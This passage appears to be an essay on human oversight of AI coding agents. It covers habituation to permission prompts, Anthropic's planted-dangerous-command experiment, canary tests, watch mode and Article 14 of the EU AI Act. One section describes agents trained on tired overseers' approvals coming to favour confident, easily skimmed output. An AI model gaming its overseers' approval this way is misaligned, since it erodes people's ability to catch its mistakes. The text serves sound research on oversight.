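Undo works well for an agent's edits to files with a saved history, but it cannot recover a password the agent has sent to a stranger. Irreversible actions like this are the strongest argument for keeping some confirmations. Van Rossum (2005), in *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?*, restates Raskin's argument and adds that there are several arguments against it, especially in the extreme form Raskin tended to favour.

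### How quickly people stop reading

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, measured how quickly such a habit forms. In their third experiment, they asked 872 people to answer the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. One line in the box showed how many times they had answered it, and only "Yes" worked. Partway through, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. Doing so let participants stop at once for the same pay, but only 14% of those using the ordinary box pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared.

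In another group, the instruction appeared after just 22 boxes, and only 13% responded to it immediately. Printing the line in yellow on black helped little. Two animations drew the eye to the line and disabled "Yes" until they finished, which raised the figure to 56% and 59%. Making people retype the line raised it to 73%.

The retyping result seems to contradict Aza Raskin's argument that forced typing draws attention to the typing and away from the decision, but the two tasks differ. In the experiment, people retyped the instruction itself, so they could hardly avoid reading it. In Raskin's example, the game Guild Wars, players must type a character's name before deleting it. This confirms which character they will delete, but does not prompt them to ask whether they want to delete it. Similarly, an overseer who had to retype a branch's name would know what the agent was about to delete,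 but might not ask whether colleagues still needed it.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied a task closer to ordinary work than answering a meaningless box for several minutes. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Some lists included one of four permissions that the researchers had told the students never to accept, such as permission to delete their photos. The students had to pass a quiz on these four before starting.

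At first, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same style of warning rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing appearance rejected 76%. The students had seen fewer than five warnings a day on average.

Given the quiz, ignorance of the rule probably doesn't explain the decline. Students might have concluded that the store was harmless because nothing bad had happened to them, but that should have affected both groups equally. The smaller decline among students who saw changing warnings suggests that the others had partly stopped paying attention. Rejections also recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings.

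Habituation can begin almost immediately. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) used brain scans and found a large drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning. Anderson, Vance and colleagues attribute habituation to how the brain works, not to laziness or carelessness. If they are right, telling overseers to be more careful will not be enough, and reducing the number of prompts may help more. Vance and colleagues report that *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) found that showing a dialog more often cut the proportion of people who immediately noticed a change to a third.

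### What a 97% approval rate can show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic had earlier reported a 93% approval rate for prompts. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve them reflexively.

Approval rates alone cannot establish this. Let *d* be the proportion of commands that are dangerous, *h* the proportion of dangerous commands that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the proportion of safe commands that the reviewer rejects. Then:

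approval rate = 1 − *dh* − (1 − *d*)*f*

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects that command and approves the other 999, for an approval rate of 99.9%. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%, so the two records differ by a single rejection.

The actual approval rate of 97% is lower than either, so on this assumption users must be rejecting many safe commands, perhaps because they want the agent to do something else. This rate is compatible with any level of vigilance, since users would reject about 2.9% of safe commands if they caught every dangerous one and about 3.0% if they caught none.

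A very long record of approvals can be more informative. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance of meeting none in 3,000 prompts is about 5%, so someone who has approved 3,000 in a row has probably approved a dangerous one. But an assessor can conclude this only if they know how common dangerous commands are, and somebody has to examine the commands to find out.

The 39% figure for plans suggests that people think about them, but it doesn't show that they would notice a danger either. A user can reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design, and may do so several times while refining it.

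Users' settings also affect the approval rate, because commands they have allowed in advance no longer produce prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Skimming some prompts may even be sensible. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a reviewer spends nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command. That is a poor use of time if the worst outcome is a lost scratch file, but well worth doing if the agent can delete a company's customer records.

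A company might learn more about an overseer's attention from review times than from approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to get longer when the agent's actions become more complex. Either pattern could mean that the overseer is paying less attention, or that they have learned to recognise common commands at a glance. The company would need a planted test to tell which.

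### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who believed they were joining a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

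Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous ones. The testers would have added little to what the classifier caught alone. They rejected 15% of the dangerous commands that it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which most needed a second check.

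Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. The decline fits research on habituation, though tiredness would also explain it. Anthropic does not say whether it timed each swap at random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others.

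Habituation during the session cannot be the whole explanation, because even early on, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. They may have brought the habit from previous work. They may also have failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs.

Some evidence suggests that this last point matters. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe a study by Schechter and others in which people did a banking task while the warning signs became increasingly alarming. Two thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, compared with a third of those using their own passwords. Claude Code users might therefore do better on their own projects than the testers did. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

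Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the results to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance.

The comparison also leaves out how often testers rejected harmless commands. Without that number, we cannot calculate the signal detection measures *d*′ (sensitivity) and *c* (bias), which separate testers' ability to recognise danger from their general willingness to approve. If testers rejected 3% of harmless commands, roughly as Claude Code users do, then *d*′ is about 0.8 and *c* about 1.5, so they were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and leaned strongly towards approval. If they rejected only 0.1%, *d*′ is about 2.0 and *c* about 2.1, so they were fairly good at telling the commands apart but extremely reluctant to reject any. Training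 in what to look for would help in the first case, but making rejection easier would help more in the second.

### What the testers' answers measure

The experiment measured whether testers detected a dangerous action, not whether they knew the agent's permission mode. A tester who approved the command may still have known from the on-screen prompt that the program was asking before each action, while one who rejected it may have had no idea what would happen to the next command.

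The result bears on Raskin's definition in another way. The effect of pressing Enter to approve depends on the waiting command, which is part of the agent's operating state. The interface is therefore modal with respect to Enter for any overseer who isn't thinking about that command, even if they know the permission mode.

We still can't conclude that the 910 testers who approved were inattentive. Some may not have read the command. Others may have read it without understanding the danger, or understood it and approved anyway. The experiment recorded the same answer in each case.

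Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found a simple way to separate some of them. In their first experiment, participants trying out online games met what looked like a request to install software. For some, the publisher's name was "Miicr0s0ft" instead of "Microsoft". The researchers then asked participants to pick the publisher's name from a list. Those who installed the software but could not identify the suspicious name had made an uninformed decision, while those who could identify it had evidently seen it and installed the software anyway. An assessor could similarly ask an overseer who approved a planted command, "What did you just approve?"

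Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how harmful each agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from people's own work. But users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, not to sessions in general.

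### How many planted tests one person needs

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show which testers are reliable. A catch rate of 13.6% might mean that everyone notices about one dangerous command in seven, or that about one person in seven notices all of them and the rest notice none. To find out whether a particular overseer is reliable, a company has to test that person repeatedly.

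Suppose an overseer catches each planted danger with probability *p*, and the results of different tests are independent. The chance of catching *n* in a row is *pⁿ*. To be 95% confident that *p* is above 0.9, an assessor needs a run of successes so long that someone with *p* = 0.9 would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The overseer must therefore pass 29 tests without a miss. After 28 successes, the chance is still 5.2%.

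| Catch rate to establish with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no misses |
| :-- | :-- |
| Above 50% | 5 |
| Above 80% | 14 |
| Above 90% | 29 |
| Above 95% | 59 |
| Above 99% | 299 |

Establishing a rate above 90% takes 46 tests if the assessor decides in advance to allow one miss. With one planted danger in every 50 prompts, the 29 tests would take 1,450 prompts. The calculation also assumes that the overseer's catch rate stays constant, which is doubtful given the decline among Anthropic's testers. An assessor should spread the tests across early and late parts of sessions, because 29 successes in the first ten minutes of the day would be weak evidence about the third hour.

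Planted tests also make dangerous commands more common. If one command in 1,000 is really dangerous and the assessor replaces one in 50 with a planted danger, the overseer encounters dangerous commands about 21 times as often as before. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they become more willing to decide that nothing is there. An overseer who performs well while tests are frequent may therefore miss a larger share of real dangers once the tests stop.

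Airport security faces the same problem, since screeners may examine bags for years without seeing a real bomb. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then displays a message saying the threat was not real. This makes apparent threats more common and gives screeners regular feedback. Over months, it also produces a record for each screener, which a single swapped command cannot do.

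The comparison with agents is limited because a gun in a suitcase is a threat whoever owns the suitcase, but whether a command is dangerous often depends on the project. Deleting a branch may be routine in one project and disastrous in another. To plant a fair test, the assessor has to know the overseer's project well enough to be sure that a careful person would reject the command. If the tests use only obvious dangers, an overseer can pass all 29 by learning to recognise those and still miss subtle ones.

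Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors, which they call canaries, for AI oversight. They suggest that when an overseer misses some, the organisation could offer a break, different work or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. If scores have consequences, people may focus on scoring well and neglect the vigilance the test was supposed to measure.

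A planted test could also measure whether overseers know the permission mode, which the swapped command did not measure. In a simulated session, the researcher could change the status-bar label from "manual mode on" to "bypass permissions on" while still requiring approval. An overseer who noticed the label should change the mode back, or at least ask about it, before giving a risky instruction. Like Anthropic's swap, this would change only what the screen displays, so a failure would do no damage. Overseers who do nothing might have missed the label or misunderstood it, so the researcher would have to ask them what they expected to happen.

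### Requiring the overseer to watch

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 systems and identified six interface features that regulators could require. One is watch mode, in which an agent needs the user's direct supervision while it works on a sensitive page, such as a bank's website or an email account. In this mode, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, also stopped taking its regular screenshots to protect the user's privacy.

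Watch mode has an advantage over asking someone to supervise for hours, because it calls for their attention when a mistake would be serious. Someone who is present can also stop the agent. But Feng and colleagues write that watching "does not guarantee meaningful attention or control", because users may become complacent or distracted. They compare it to Tesla's Full Self-Driving, where drivers must keep their hands on the wheel but may still be inattentive. The Volvo track experiments support this, since most of the drivers who crashed despite reminders had their hands on the wheel.

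If watch mode activates too rarely, the agent may handle sensitive information unsupervised, but if it activates too often, it interrupts the user's work and its requests may become as routine as permission prompts. Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators test how required features affect users, in case the features backfire. For watch mode, researchers could plant the same dangerous action in sessions with and without it and compare how many people step in, to measure how much requiring people to watch helps.

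### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Habituation to a prompt can develop in minutes and partly wear off overnight. Mitchell and colleagues make the more serious claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" by weakening the skills it requires. As people hand over more work to agents, they get less practice at doing it themselves and become less able to spot mistakes or take over. Their argument extends Bainbridge's, which was about industrial automation, to AI agents.

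They also describe how training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals will favour agents that produce more of it. The next overseers will then find it even harder to notice what is wrong.

The paper argues for a position using other people's research, much of it about AI use in general. For example, it cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. Anthropic's experiment does not establish a lasting loss of skill either, because each tester took part in only one session. To test directly whether overseers lose skill, researchers would have to follow them for months and regularly check how well they could do the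 work without the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to three opposing views. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions while a long plan is under way. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time. Evaluating results and authorising actions are different tasks, but that difference does not show that people will fail to adapt. People could change how they supervise, for instance by reviewing a batch of related changes instead of answering dozens of prompts.

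Mitchell and colleagues see better explanations and records of the agent's actions as only part of the solution, and some of their own proposals are tools of this kind. They argue that explanations only help people who still have the attention and skill to assess them, and that a persuasive explanation can increase misplaced trust. They also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff and stop rewarding people for the volume of work they approve.

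The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training on human preferences cannot correct for the weaknesses of the people who supply them. This reply is strongest for irreversible actions. For routine commands, Anthropic's results suggest that an automated reviewer can already do better than the average person clicking through prompts, though it is far from perfect.

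Handing routine approvals to a classifier fits Mitchell and colleagues' own advice to treat human attention as scarce and save it for decisions that need judgement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. With fewer prompts, overseers are less likely to approve each one out of habit, but they also get less practice and encounter dangers less often. An organisation that adopts this approach therefore has a stronger reason to use planted tests and to have overseers regularly do the work unaided.

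### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI used for certain purposes in hiring, education and policing. A coding agent that tidies up someone's project would not normally count as high-risk.

Under the Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong), and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse that output. Article 14 places the duty mainly on providers, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.

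Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company therefore has to check the amended timetable for its own type of system.

The evidence from approvals and planted tests bears on some of these abilities more than others:

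| Ability | Approval record | Planted test |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Notice anomalies | Little evidence, since safe commands dominate | Direct evidence, for the kinds of danger tested |
| Resist automation bias | Weak evidence, even if review times are included | Good evidence, if the test presents a plausible but wrong suggestion |
| Interpret the output | None | Only with a follow-up question |
| Override or stop the system | Shows that the person can reject actions | Shows whether they do so when it matters |

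None of this evidence could prove compliance by itself. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks and context of use. But if a provider relied on human approval to prevent serious harm, and a realistic test showed that overseers caught only one danger in seven, it would be hard to argue that people could oversee the system effectively.

The Act also expects overseers to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations. An overseer could pass 29 planted tests by recognising dangerous commands and still not know that the agent will keep working when they leave. To check whether the overseer knows this, an assessor would have to ask them what they expect the agent to do.
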